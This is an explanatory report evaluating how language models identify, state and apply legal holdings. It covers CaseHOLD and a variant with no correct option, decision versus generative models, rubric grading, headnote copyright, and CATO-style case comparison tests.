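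Chen and colleagues claim that surface pattern matching cannot solve CaseHOLD. If they mean counting shared words, they are probably right about the harder questions. The BiLSTM, the older network in the CaseHOLD paper, could learn word clues from tens of thousands of questions and still scored only 0.399. But that is twice the score for guessing, and the *Wright-Barker* question shows that word clues are enough to answer some items. Without a proper word-matching score, nobody can say how many. If they mean that a model has to connect the cited case with what it held, the evidence is against them, since models do nearly as well when the case is fictitious or its citation is missing. A score of 88% is good evidence that a model can read legal prose and tell which point a citation supports, but weak evidence that it could find the rule in an opinion.

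An experiment could test whether a model identifies the holding from the case or only completes the later judge's argument. Researchers would give the model the full cited opinion and a later passage that misdescribes it, then offer the true holding and the misdescription as options. A model that had read the case would choose the true holding, while one that was only completing the later judge's argument would choose the misdescription. CaseHOLD's scoring would mark the misdescription correct because it takes the later judge's words as the answer.

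## What models do when no offered holding is correct

Every standard CaseHOLD question includes the right answer among its five options, so the benchmark doesn't test what a model does when all of them are wrong. A lawyer's search results may not include the right case, either because the search missed it or because there isn't one. Demir tested this situation by removing the right answer from some of the questions.

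### Removing the correct holding

Demir added a sixth option to all 5,314 questions in CaseHOLD's test set, stating that none of the listed holdings is the one the judge cited the case for. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions (31%), Demir also replaced the correct holding with one from another case, so that "none" became the right answer. A program picked each replacement by the same method used to pick CaseHOLD's distractors. The other 3,644 questions kept their correct holding.

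A model can make two new mistakes. A wrong pick is choosing a holding when none is correct. A false abstention is answering "none" when the correct holding is on the list.

In one altered question, a judge writes that it isn't the court's job "to introduce a remedy that in hindsight appears better for the appellant", and then cites *In re Bernal*. In paraphrase, the five holdings on offer are:

- A. The remedy sought under the Fourth Amendment is suppression of the evidence.
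- B. The remedy in a case about prison conditions must address actual injuries.
- C. There is no good reason to distinguish a claim raised too late from a remedy pursued too late.
- D. A retroactive award of benefits is a proper remedy.
- E. When there is no evidence, the remedy is "rendition", a final judgment by the appeal court itself.

All six generative models (ordinary language models that write text) that Demir tested chose C. All five options mention a remedy, but only C concerns someone who acted too late. That makes it an understandable choice, since the passage suggests that the appellant has missed a chance.

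The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *In re Bernal* (2000) concerns how a company that acquires a debt during a lawsuit can enter the case. Martha Bernal asked a bankruptcy court to cancel her student loans. The agency that held the loans never responded, and the court recorded its default. Six days later the agency transferred the loans to a company, which asked to join the case as a new party. The Ninth Circuit held that the company should have asked to take the agency's place, under a rule that leaves the decision to the trial court. The company never did, so it lost. The opinion does not compare late claims with late remedies.

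Three of the four decision models in Demir's test correctly answered "none".

### What a decision model returns

Decision models return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes the first of them, Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev handles yes/no questions, choices from a list and ratings on a scale. For the *Bernal* question, a decision model might return 0.30 for C, 0.05 for each of the other holdings and 0.50 for "none" (these numbers are invented). Willison points out that the numbers come without an explanation.

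TypeSafe trains Jev to return calibrated probabilities, so answers with a probability of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time. TypeSafe's founder claims that Jev "can't hallucinate" (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). That is true only in the sense that Jev can't invent a case, since it can still choose the wrong one from a list.

The probabilities for the options in a list always add up to 1, so a high probability may mean only that an option is better than its rivals. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave two decision models, Jev and Liquid AI's d1, lists with no correct choice. Both answered every list, and their average top probability ranged from 0.49 to 0.87.

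### How often each model picked a holding

| Model | Kind | Wrong picks (of 1,670) | False abstentions (of 3,644) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 73.6% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
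| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% | 60.8% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% | 62.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | 50.1% |

Eight of the ten models picked a holding in more than 40% of the questions that had no correct one. Gemini and pplx-decider tied on the standard test but were almost 19 points apart on this measure.

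Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the lists that did contain the correct holding. The wrong-pick rate can mislead on its own, because a program that always answered "none" would make no wrong picks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Demir also tested, leaned heavily toward answering "none". Before any training on the task, it made wrong picks in only 21.8% of cases but falsely abstained in 58.1%.

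A fairer comparison measures how well a model distinguishes questions that have a correct holding from those that don't. Given one random question of each kind, Jev assigns the higher probability of "none" to the one without a correct holding 78% of the time and pplx-decider does so 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So Jev's low wrong-pick rate reflects a greater tendency to answer "none" more than a better ability to recognise missing holdings. A user can make pplx-decider more cautious by lowering the probability of "none" at which it abstains. In Demir's comparison, when this threshold was set so that pplx-decider falsely abstained as often as Gemini, it recognised 57.7% of the questions without a correct holding, while Gemini recognised 62.2%.

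Decision models can be less cautious than generative models. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), "none of the above" was the right answer to 115 medical questions. Jev, a decision model, chose it for 53.9% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a generative model, chose it for 73.9%.

A user can also ask a generative model how confident it is, but the answer may not help much. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 60% of the questions where none was correct, and its average stated confidence in those picks was 91%. Demir found that rejecting every answer below 90% confidence considerably reduced the wrong picks, though a user would need questions with known answers to find the right cutoff.

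The generative models might have done better with a different prompt. Demir used one prompt for each kind of model, and its instruction to identify the court's holding implies that the list contains it. Only the sixth option suggests that it might not. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found that such wording had a large effect when they removed the correct option from mathematics questions and allowed the models to abstain. When the prompt mentioned only a penalty for wrong answers, Gemini 3.0 Flash still picked an option in 31.2% of the questions that it had reliably solved in their original form. Adding an instruction to abstain if no option was valid lowered the rate to 9.1%. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

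Demir also ran the generative models with reasoning set to the lowest level above none. With more reasoning, they might pick wrong holdings less often, but Demir cites earlier research in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining.

### Why rejecting a list is harder than ranking it

A model can answer a standard CaseHOLD question by ranking the options. In the earlier example, a judge cites *Marsh v. Corner Cycles* in a dispute over a gym's emailed waiver. A model might score the true holding at 0.9 for its resemblance to the passage and a holding that gyms must maintain their equipment at 0.5, and so choose correctly. If someone removes the true holding, the one about equipment ranks highest, and a model that only ranks will choose it. To reject it, the model has to recognise that a rule about equipment does not support a sentence about waivers, even if the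 other options resemble the passage less.

The altered questions test understanding better than the originals because, the results suggest, many correct answers on the standard test depend on having the right option there to compare with the others. Gemini missed 11.8% of the standard questions but picked a wrong holding on 37.8% of the altered ones. Even if those wrong picks included every question it would have missed in the standard form, they would also include at least 26% of the altered questions where Gemini could probably find the correct holding when it was listed but accepted a wrong one when it was not. The same calculation gives at least 53% for GPT-4o-mini.

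Kim and Jung measured how often models pick an option when none is correct, using mathematics questions that each model had answered correctly in all three runs. When they removed the correct option and explicitly told the models to abstain, GPT-5 still picked an option on 10.2% of these questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano on 45.5%. Mathematics probably makes rejection easier, since a model can work out the answer and see that it isn't listed. GPT-5-mini picked an option on 12.8% of the mathematics questions and 42.2% of a smaller set from many subjects, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

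A model could still do well on Demir's altered questions without understanding much law. The replacement holdings had an average similarity of only 0.28 to the ones they replaced, so many were probably about a different topic. A model could reject those by answering "none" whenever no option was close enough in topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) found that this kind of check fails on finer distinctions. Models caught 93% to 100% of citations that pointed to the wrong case. When a citation in a court opinion pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37% to 61%, and they accepted the rest because the topic matched.

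The way the program builds the lists may also reveal which questions were altered. The four distractors in an unaltered question all resemble the correct holding, while the five holdings in an altered question all resemble a statement that has been removed. A model trained on enough examples could learn this difference. After Demir trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 questions with their answers, its accuracy rose from 43.6% to 74.9%, higher than every model in the table except Gemini. Some of that gain could come from learning this pattern.

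Demir acknowledges that the test covers only one way the right authority can be missing. In practice, a case may also have been overruled, may come from the wrong jurisdiction, or may never have existed.

### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Decision models are cheap enough that a user can check every answer against one. Under Demir's agreement rule, the user accepts Gemini's answer if pplx-decider chooses the same option, and otherwise sends the question to a person. The results below cover 3,720 questions, because Demir set the rest aside to tune other rules. A review counts as needless if the correct holding was on the list.

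| | Correct | Wrong citations | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 78.5% | 18.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees | 78.0% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

The rule prevents about 335 wrong citations but adds about 360 needless reviews, and it raises the cost of running Gemini by about 1%. The figures in the first column are slightly inflated because the scoring counts a question with no correct holding as correct if it goes to a person. The rule therefore loses some correct citations, but the questions it sends to a person make up for them in the score.

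The rule can catch a mistake only if just one of the two models makes it. In about half of the cases where Gemini cited a wrong holding, pplx-decider chose the same one. Comparing two generative models would not have helped on the *Bernal* question, because all six chose C. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which used both kinds of model to grade text, also reports that they make mistakes in the same places. Agreement between the two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers would be.

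### How much worse a wrong citation is

Accuracy treats a wrong citation and a needless review as equally bad. But a needless review costs a lawyer the time to look something up, while a wrong citation may reach a court and lead to sanctions. Demir accounts for this by scoring each policy with a simple formula:

cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

Here k is the number of needless reviews that would be as bad as one wrong citation. The table applies the formula to Demir's figures per 100 questions and adds a third policy, in which a person checks everything. This policy produces no wrong citations if the person makes no mistakes. It produces 68.6 needless reviews, because 68.6% of the lists contain the correct holding.

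| Policy | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
| Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |
| A person checks every question | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 |

If the two errors are equally bad, Gemini alone is slightly better than the agreement rule. The agreement rule is better than Gemini alone once k is above about 1.1, and having a person check everything is better than both once k is above about 6.

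Other ways of combining the models can be more cautious. Under Demir's veto rule, the user accepts the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability of "none" is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold sends more questions to a person. When k was 5, some combination of two models beat either model alone for every pair Demir tested. When k was 10, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half the questions to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

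These results also depend on how often the right holding is missing. Demir set that share at 31%, but the rate in real legal research could be very different. The formula also ignores the time a person spends on lists with no correct holding. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k and presents the three values as illustrations. The right value of k would differ between someone drafting a first motion without a lawyer and a firm filing an appeal. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should choose k, not the company selling the tool.

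## Stating the rule from the text of an opinion

A lawyer who reads a new opinion has to write out its holding rather than choose one from a list. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, doubt that language models can do this well. They describe the ratio decidendi, or holding, as "an abstract legal concept, not an explicit piece of text". To state it, a reader has to decide which facts mattered and what principle connects them to the result. Linna and Linna think current AI systems are good at finding patterns of meaning in text but struggle with the independent value judgments this work requires.

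They are right that a holding is not a passage to be found in the opinion, and no sentence of the opinion in *Marsh v. Corner Cycles*, the invented case of the late ticket, states it. But they did not test any models, so their doubt about them is a prediction. A language model can write sentences that appear nowhere in its source. It can therefore state a rule that the opinion leaves unstated, though that rule may not be the correct holding.

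### Writing a rule from one paragraph

In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) had models write legal propositions from decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. A legal proposition is a general statement of what the law is, of the kind found in legal textbooks. Xu and colleagues took five paragraphs from each of ten decisions and gave the models each paragraph, some paragraphs linked to it by citation, and instructions written by legal experts.

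One paragraph concerned a country's duty to carry out a sentence that a court in another EU country had imposed. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, turned the paragraph into a rule that the country receiving such a judgment has a general duty to recognise and execute it. The experts gave this rule the top overall mark.

Two annotators, a final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law, rated 100 propositions. GPT-OSS wrote half of them and OLMo 3, a much smaller open model, wrote the rest. (A third model, which its developers had trained specifically on legal text, looked less promising at an early stage, so the annotators did not rate its work.)

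The annotators first checked whether each proposition had a stance, an object and a specification, the three components the rubric requires. They judged 95 of the 100 valid. The other five lacked an object, which has to be a legal norm and not a fact. "The shop handed over the ticket too late" would fail because it reports what happened in *Marsh* without saying what the law is. The annotators then scored each proposition from 1 to 3 on five qualities and overall.

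| Quality | All decisions | Well-established decisions | Recent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact independence (leaves out the facts of the case) | 2.96 | 2.98 | 2.95 |
| Fidelity (the paragraph and its context support it) | 2.95 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| Generality | 2.65 | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conciseness | 2.48 | 2.58 | 2.38 |
| Source independence (does not lean on references to legal sources) | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.11 |
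| Overall | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.35 |

These scores are evidence against a strong form of Linna and Linna's objection. Even fairly small models can write a general rule from the right paragraph that trained readers accept as faithful to that paragraph.

Xu and colleagues compared well-established decisions with recent ones because models may have memorised older cases and the commentary on them. Recent decisions scored lower overall, at 2.35 against 2.66. But fidelity was only 0.03 lower, which could easily be chance, while source independence was 0.41 lower. The propositions from recent decisions were therefore about as accurate as the others and mainly worse in style. The legal experts suspected that the scores differed because the two groups of decisions are structured differently. The comparison can't show whether memorisation helped, because each group had only five decisions and the well-established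 ones were picked by hand.

The larger limitation is that Xu and colleagues chose the paragraphs, so the models did not have to find the part of the judgment that mattered. The rubric also has no criterion for whether the court needed the proposition to decide the case. If a model were given only the remark in *Marsh* about a notice on the wall, it might write that a shop may be able to rely on a disclaimer that customers can read before they hand over their property. That sentence could score close to full marks because it is concise, general and faithful to the remark, even though it is a dictum.

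The Court of Justice is also not a common-law court. Much of its work is interpreting EU legislation, and the paragraph about foreign sentences already discussed the duties of states in general terms. A model that starts from such a paragraph needs to do little generalizing, which probably helps explain the near-perfect score for fact independence. In *Marsh*, by contrast, it would have to generalize from a green bicycle to a rule about customers' goods.

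### Finding the rule in a whole judgment

A task in *LegalBench* tests whether a model can identify the parts of an opinion. The model sorts paragraphs from decisions of the US courts of appeals into facts, procedural history, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion and decree. Chen and colleagues included 367 of these paragraphs in their 2026 evaluation as a basic test of comprehension, reasoning that a reader must separate the essential parts of a decision from the incidental ones before doing anything harder.

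The label "rule" does not mean the holding, however. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) sets out a similar labelling scheme, in which statutes, legal standards and the holdings of earlier cases count as rule. Passages where the court applies the law to the facts count as analysis, including its intermediate conclusions. Under this scheme, the statement in *Marsh* that a customer cannot agree to a term she has had no chance to read would be a rule, and the court's point that Ms Marsh received the ticket too late would be analysis. The holding draws on both, so a model that labelled every paragraph correctly would still have to write the holding.

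*Making Judicial Reasoning Visible* (Chih and Hou, 2025) avoids this difficulty by defining a holding as a single sentence. Chih and Hou trained a model to find sentences in Taiwanese criminal judgments that interpret an abstract legal concept. Their example explains that "other security equipment" in a law on theft includes door locks, windows and air vents. They report that the model found over 90% of the target passages with about 80% precision, although their abstract gives an accuracy of about 70%. Either result is respectable for a model trained on 999 sentences. The example cites earlier decisions for its interpretation, however, so it may only restate settled law. Such sentences are useful to collect, but a common-law lawyer would not call them holdings.

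*SG-LegalCite* (2026) covers Singapore, a common-law jurisdiction. A language model reads each paragraph in which a judge cites an earlier case and extracts the principle that the case illustrates, keeping the judge's formal wording where there is any. Experts then check a sample. As in CaseHOLD, the principle comes from the later judgment, so the model never has to work out the rule from the cited opinion.

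The most thorough test on complete judgments comes from Italian tax courts. *Legal Summarisation through LLMs* (2023) reported that tax judges and lawyers were satisfied with GPT-4's summaries of these cases and with the related information it extracted, including the legal issues and the criteria for the decision. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) went further in *From Judgments to Issues* by measuring what a model missed. They used DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose model, to process 328,605 judgments at about a third of a cent each. For every issue, the model wrote a question beginning with "whether", the court's answer, the relevant facts, the authorities and the judge's reasoning.

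The question and answer together come close to a holding. In one case, a snail farmer bought a tractor before the farm produced anything, and the tax authority refused to refund the VAT. The model stated the issue as whether a new agricultural business that is not yet productive can deduct the tax on a capital asset. The answer was yes, because the purchase was related to the business.

Two experts with doctorates in tax law tested the results on 50 judgments, listing the issues in each judgment before looking at the model's list. The model extracted 78 issues, of which an expert considered only 4 absent from the judgment. Omissions were more common. The model found only 70% of one expert's issues and 82% of the other's, partly because the prompt told it to extract the main issues, "typically one or two". The experts did not fully agree with each other. In the 20 judgments that they both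 read, one listed 47 issues and the other listed only 37 of those 47.

This is good evidence that a model can read a whole judgment and report what the court decided, but not that it can tell a holding from a dictum. Piccioli and colleagues count any legal question that the judge explicitly decides with reasons, which is closer to Judge Kozinski's position in *United States v. Johnson* than to Wambaugh's test. Their procedure doesn't check whether the court had to decide the question. This distinction matters less in Italy because, as Linna and Linna note, continental legal systems have no formal rule of binding precedent.

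Stating a case's result is also easier for models than including everything that limits it. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test built from Korean court decisions, has models judge prepared statements instead of writing their own. In one task, a model reads a full decision and classifies a summary of it as correct or incorrect. Three Korean attorneys reviewed the answers. The best of 13 models, OpenAI's gpt-5.4, had a macro F1 of 0.835 overall. It scored 0.933 on statements testing for invented content but only 0.533 on those testing for omissions. The 13 models averaged 0.450 on omissions, no better than guessing on an even mix of true and false statements.

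That average covers four tasks, and the hardest by far was spotting when a relevant precedent was missing from a list, so the models probably did somewhat better on summaries. They also had to answer in at most 64 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room for reasoning. Two of their mistakes involved a case in which the Supreme Court of Korea held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. One model accepted a summary that gave this conclusion but omitted the evidence for it and the Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. A lawyer who relied on that summary would know who won but not how far the ruling reached. Another model accepted a summary that misstated the rule by reducing capacity to something like a fixed IQ threshold, which the Court had not adopted.

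No published study appears to have had lawyers grade holdings that models wrote from complete common-law opinions, and none appears to have tested whether models can separate holdings from dicta. Piccioli and colleagues mention two earlier projects on the ratio decidendi, one on Brazilian decisions and one on Italian rulings about deaths caused by drivers, but both countries have civil-law systems. This gap is serious because the theories of Wambaugh, Goodhart, and Abramowicz and Stearns are about separating holdings from dicta. Researchers could test models on the cases that Klein and Devins collected, in which a lower court rejected a higher court's statement as a dictum. They could give a model the higher court's opinion and see whether the holding it writes includes the rejected statement. Lawyers would need to check the lower courts' classifications, since judges also make mistakes in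 separating holdings from dicta.

### Holdings recalled from a citation

An earlier and widely cited paper, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), gave four models the name and citation of a federal case and asked for its central holding. The models did not see the opinion, so they could answer only from memory. They were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all now far out of date.

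Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for this task, so they looked for contradictions. They asked a model the same question twice, with settings that allow its answers to vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be wrong. By this measure, the models hallucinated, or made up false information, in at least 63% of their responses about central holdings. The true rate was probably higher, because this test misses mistakes that a model repeats.

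Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later showed how much higher it might be. To get examples of misstated holdings for LePhantomCite, a test of citation-checking systems, they took 300 answers from the earlier experiment, one for each case. Where they could, they chose an answer from a model that had not contradicted itself, to get a more even mix of right and wrong answers. That gave them 115 consistent answers and 185 contradictory ones. They then checked all 300 by hand against Westlaw and confirmed only 42, or 14%.

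This result is worse for the models because the selection favoured the answers most likely to be right. Even if all 42 correct answers were among the 115 consistent ones, the other 73 were wrong. So a model that gave the same holding twice was more likely to be wrong than right.

These results measure what the chatbots of 2023 recalled about a sample of mostly obscure cases, so they are not a fair estimate of how often a current model misstates an opinion it has in front of it. Newer models recall more, judging by Demir's citation-only test, although in that test they had to pick a holding rather than write one. Consistency is still a poor substitute for checking the case.

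### Grading when several answers are defensible

Checking a written holding is hard because the grader has to decide what counts as correct. *Donoghue v Stevenson*, for example, supports several defensible holdings, and a grader whose answer key listed only one would mark the others wrong.

The easiest method is to count shared words. ROUGE, a family of measures that researchers often use to score summaries, works this way. In its simplest form, the score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Suppose the answer key for *Marsh* is "A repair shop cannot rely on a disclaimer that the customer had no chance to read before handing over the goods."

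| Statement to grade | Score | Legal assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A repair shop can rely on a disclaimer that the customer had no chance to read before handing over the goods. | 0.95 | The opposite of the holding |
| A repair shop can rely on a notice on the wall that the customer could read before handing over the goods. | 0.71 | An overstated version of the dictum |
| A late ticket in small print did not protect the shop that lost Ms Marsh's bicycle. | 0.22 | Too narrow, and the print size played no part in the reasoning |
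| Terms shown to customers only after a business has taken their property do not bind them. | 0.11 | Defensible, though broad |

This ranking is the reverse of the correct one. Real headnotes are less contrived than these examples, but word-based scores don't do well on them either. *Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (2024), a study of Swiss court decisions, had legal experts score 189 headnotes written by three models. The experts' scores had correlations of 0.14 to 0.26 with the automatic scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Language models used as graders did about as badly.

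The experts in that evaluation compared each generated headnote with the original and did not consult the decision. They treated the original as ideal and penalised any departure from it. This makes grading quicker and more uniform, but a model that stated the same ruling at a different, equally defensible level of generality would lose marks.

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by using a rubric instead of a model answer, and they also tried to automate the grading. GPT-OSS agreed with the two experts almost as closely as they agreed with each other (0.91 and 0.93, against 0.94, on a scale that corrects for chance). When it gave only an overall score, without working through the rubric, its agreement fell to 0.85. These results are useful for designing such tests, but the high figures are less impressive than they look because the experts gave most propositions top marks, so a lenient grader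 would usually agree with them. The two other models tested as graders gave every proposition the maximum score. GPT-OSS was also grading its own work in half of the cases, and its scores did not show the difference that the experts had found between recent and well-established decisions.

Human graders have trouble with breadth as well. The two tax-law experts who worked with Piccioli and colleagues scored the model's output on nine scales from 1 to 5. They agreed perfectly on how well it had stated the outcome, but gave the same score only 64% of the time on whether it had framed the issue at the right level of generality, the lowest figure for any scale. Their scores were rarely more than a point apart, so the disagreement was mild, but it concerned the same question that divided readers of *Donoghue*.

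Grading a holding against a list of requirements would probably be fairer than grading it against one ideal sentence. For *Marsh*, an acceptable statement must lead to a win for the customer and must mention that the disclaimer came too late. It must not depend on the small print or include the remark about wall notices. It may refer to repair shops or to businesses that take in customers' goods. By this list, the first three statements in the table fail and the fourth passes. Lawyers would have to write a list for every case, which is expensive. For a case like *Donoghue* they would argue about what belongs on it, but at least the argument would be about the law rather than the wording.

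### Headnotes and the ROSS ruling

Publishers have already paid people to write out the rules in opinions on a very large scale. Xu and colleagues point out that the leading American providers of legal information employ editors to write headnotes. For training a model to state holdings, headnotes have an advantage over the holding statements in CaseHOLD, because editors write them to summarise the opinion rather than to support a point in another case, as judges do when they write holding statements.

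Headnotes are still an imperfect answer key because they summarise points of law, and not every point of law in an opinion is part of its holding. Some collections are also selective. Piccioli and colleagues explain that the Italian equivalent, the *massima*, covers issues chosen for their novelty and their importance to the uniform interpretation of the law. A training set made up only of these summaries would contain few routine rulings.

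Copyright law is also an obstacle in the United States. On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS, the start-up that had trained a search engine on Westlaw's material. In an opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves, the court rejected ROSS's defence of fair use, the exception that permits some copying without a licence. ROSS lost even though its search engine returned only passages from judicial opinions, which anyone may copy.

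The court distinguished ROSS's product from generative AI, so whether a company may train a language model on headnotes without permission remains open. A model trained on Westlaw's headnotes to write new ones would produce a direct substitute for them, which seems no easier to defend than what ROSS did. The ruling binds federal trial courts only in the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and Delaware, but a developer that wants to sell nationwide can't easily ignore it.

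Researchers without a licence can still use judges' own statements of the holding, which have the same limits as in CaseHOLD, or they can pay lawyers to read opinions and write new statements of the rule.

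## Applying a precedent to new facts

Someone who understands a holding can say which new cases it covers. The holding of *Marsh v. Corner Cycles*, the invented case of the late ticket, plainly covers a second repair shop that hands over its disclaimer too late. It probably covers a dry cleaner that does the same with a coat. A free cloakroom at a theatre is harder, because the customer pays nothing and may expect less. A model can copy the wording of a rule from an opinion, but it can't copy an answer about the cloakroom, because the opinion doesn't mention one.

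Researchers in AI and law have worked on this problem since the 1980s, mostly with American trade secret cases. In these cases, the plaintiff, usually a company, claims that the defendant wrongly took valuable information that the company had kept secret.

### How HYPO and CATO compare cases

*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes HYPO, a program that generates arguments about a trade secret dispute by comparing it with earlier ones. HYPO places each case on scales called dimensions. One is the number of times the plaintiff disclosed the secret, and each disclosure weakens the claim. *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain* (Aleven and Ashley, 1995) presents HYPO's successor CATO, a tutoring system for law students. CATO replaces the scales with 26 factors, 13 for each side, of the kind later used in the reason model.

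CATO builds an argument in three steps. One side cites a precedent, the other attacks the comparison, and the first replies. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* works through an example with two invented precedents and an undecided case, *Bribed*.

| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deceived* | Took security measures; defendant used deception | Told outsiders the secret; information available elsewhere | Plaintiff |
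| *NoMeasures* | Defendant bribed an employee | Told outsiders the secret; information available elsewhere | Defendant |
| *Bribed* | Took security measures; defendant bribed an employee | Told outsiders the secret; others could reverse-engineer the product | Undecided |

The plaintiff in *Bribed* cites *Deceived*, because both plaintiffs took security measures and both told some outsiders the secret. The defendant points to two differences. Nobody used deception in *Bribed*, and competitors could learn the secret by taking the product apart, which was not a factor in *Deceived*. The defendant also cites *NoMeasures*, which also shares two factors with *Bribed*.

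Whether a difference matters depends on the broader concern it bears on, and CATO arranges its factors in a hierarchy under such concerns. Deception and bribery are both improper ways to get information, so the bribe can substitute for the missing deception. Reverse engineering and public sources are both ways to get information without the plaintiff's help, and the plaintiff in *Deceived* won even though the information was available elsewhere. *NoMeasures* is a poor counterexample because that plaintiff took no security measures. Without the hierarchy, a program might generate the reply that the bribe makes up for the risk of reverse engineering, which makes little sense because a bribe has no bearing on whether the information was secret.

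The plaintiff could also cite a real case, *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The distillery argued that the recipe was not a trade secret because others could easily duplicate it, and the Alabama court ruled that this alone did not defeat the claim. *Mason* involved a breach of confidence and no bribe, but that difference concerns how the defendant got the recipe, not whether it was secret. Mason's product was also unique, unlike the one in *Bribed*. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* leaves uniqueness out of the court's reason because the court did not mention it when explaining why easy duplication did not defeat the claim. Applying a precedent still depends on having found the court's reason, since a reader who included uniqueness would conclude that *Mason* does not settle the point in *Bribed*.

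HYPO and CATO both need a person to describe the cases first. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) explains that the facts don't determine which factors are present. A company may have locked its filing cabinets, but someone has to judge whether that was an adequate security measure, and earlier cases show which measures courts have found adequate. CATO also leaves the user to decide which side has the stronger argument.

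### A staged test for language models

In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) turned CATO's method into a test for language models. The test had three stages of 253 questions each. A program generated pairs of cases with four factors each, and another program worked out the correct answers from fixed rules. The models received the factors as lists, along with the hierarchy for the later stages, and never had to read an opinion.

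In the first stage, the model finds distinctions, which are differences that weaken the comparison between the two cases. A distinction is either a fact that helped the winner of the precedent and is missing from the new case, or one that helps the side that lost the precedent and appears only in the new case. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a company lost its claim against a former employee because it had no security measures. In the new case, another company had no security measures and had waived confidentiality, but its employee knew that the information was confidential. The employee's knowledge is a distinction because it helps the plaintiff, but the waiver is not, because it makes the defendant's case stronger than it was in the precedent.

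The second stage asks how much one distinction matters. The plaintiff can emphasise it if it supports some concern on which the precedent offered the plaintiff nothing. The defendant can downplay it if the precedent had another fact that supported the same concern. In the example, the employee's knowledge shows that he had notice of confidentiality. Nothing in the precedent did the same for the plaintiff, so the plaintiff can emphasise the distinction and the defendant can't downplay it. Zhang and colleagues call such a distinction significant. (The full rules also mark some links in the hierarchy as weak, and a strong fact on the other side can block a weak link.)

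In the third stage, the model must find every significant distinction between two cases without help from the earlier stages. All six models answered every first-stage question correctly. The table shows their scores in the other two stages and how many more thinking tokens they used on wrong answers than on right ones.

| Model | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant distinctions | Extra thinking when wrong, second stage | Extra thinking when wrong, third stage |
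|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 23.3% | 45% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 21.7% | −1% | −6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 78.7% | 34.0% | 18% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1% | 22.5% | 19% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 11.5% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 30.0% | 0.0% | – | – |

Accuracy drops sharply in the third stage partly because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The pair of cases that Zhang and colleagues discuss in detail has four distinctions. If the thinking version of Qwen judged each one with its second-stage accuracy, it would get all four right about 38% of the time (0.787⁴), which is close to its actual score. The same calculation gives 72% for GPT-5, which scored only 23%. GPT-5 therefore seems to have had trouble with the comparison as a whole, unless the third-stage pairs were also harder in some other way.

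The answer key follows the formal rules, which are cruder than legal judgment. In one pair, the parties' products were identical in the new case but not in the precedent, and gpt-oss classified this as a significant distinction. Under the key, that answer was wrong because the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques, which support one of the same broad issues in a different way. A lawyer might well agree with the model's answer, since identical products suggest that the defendant copied something, while invasive techniques show how the defendant got it. In CATO, a reply to a distinction is more persuasive when the two facts share a narrow concern, but under Zhang and colleagues' rules any shared concern is enough.

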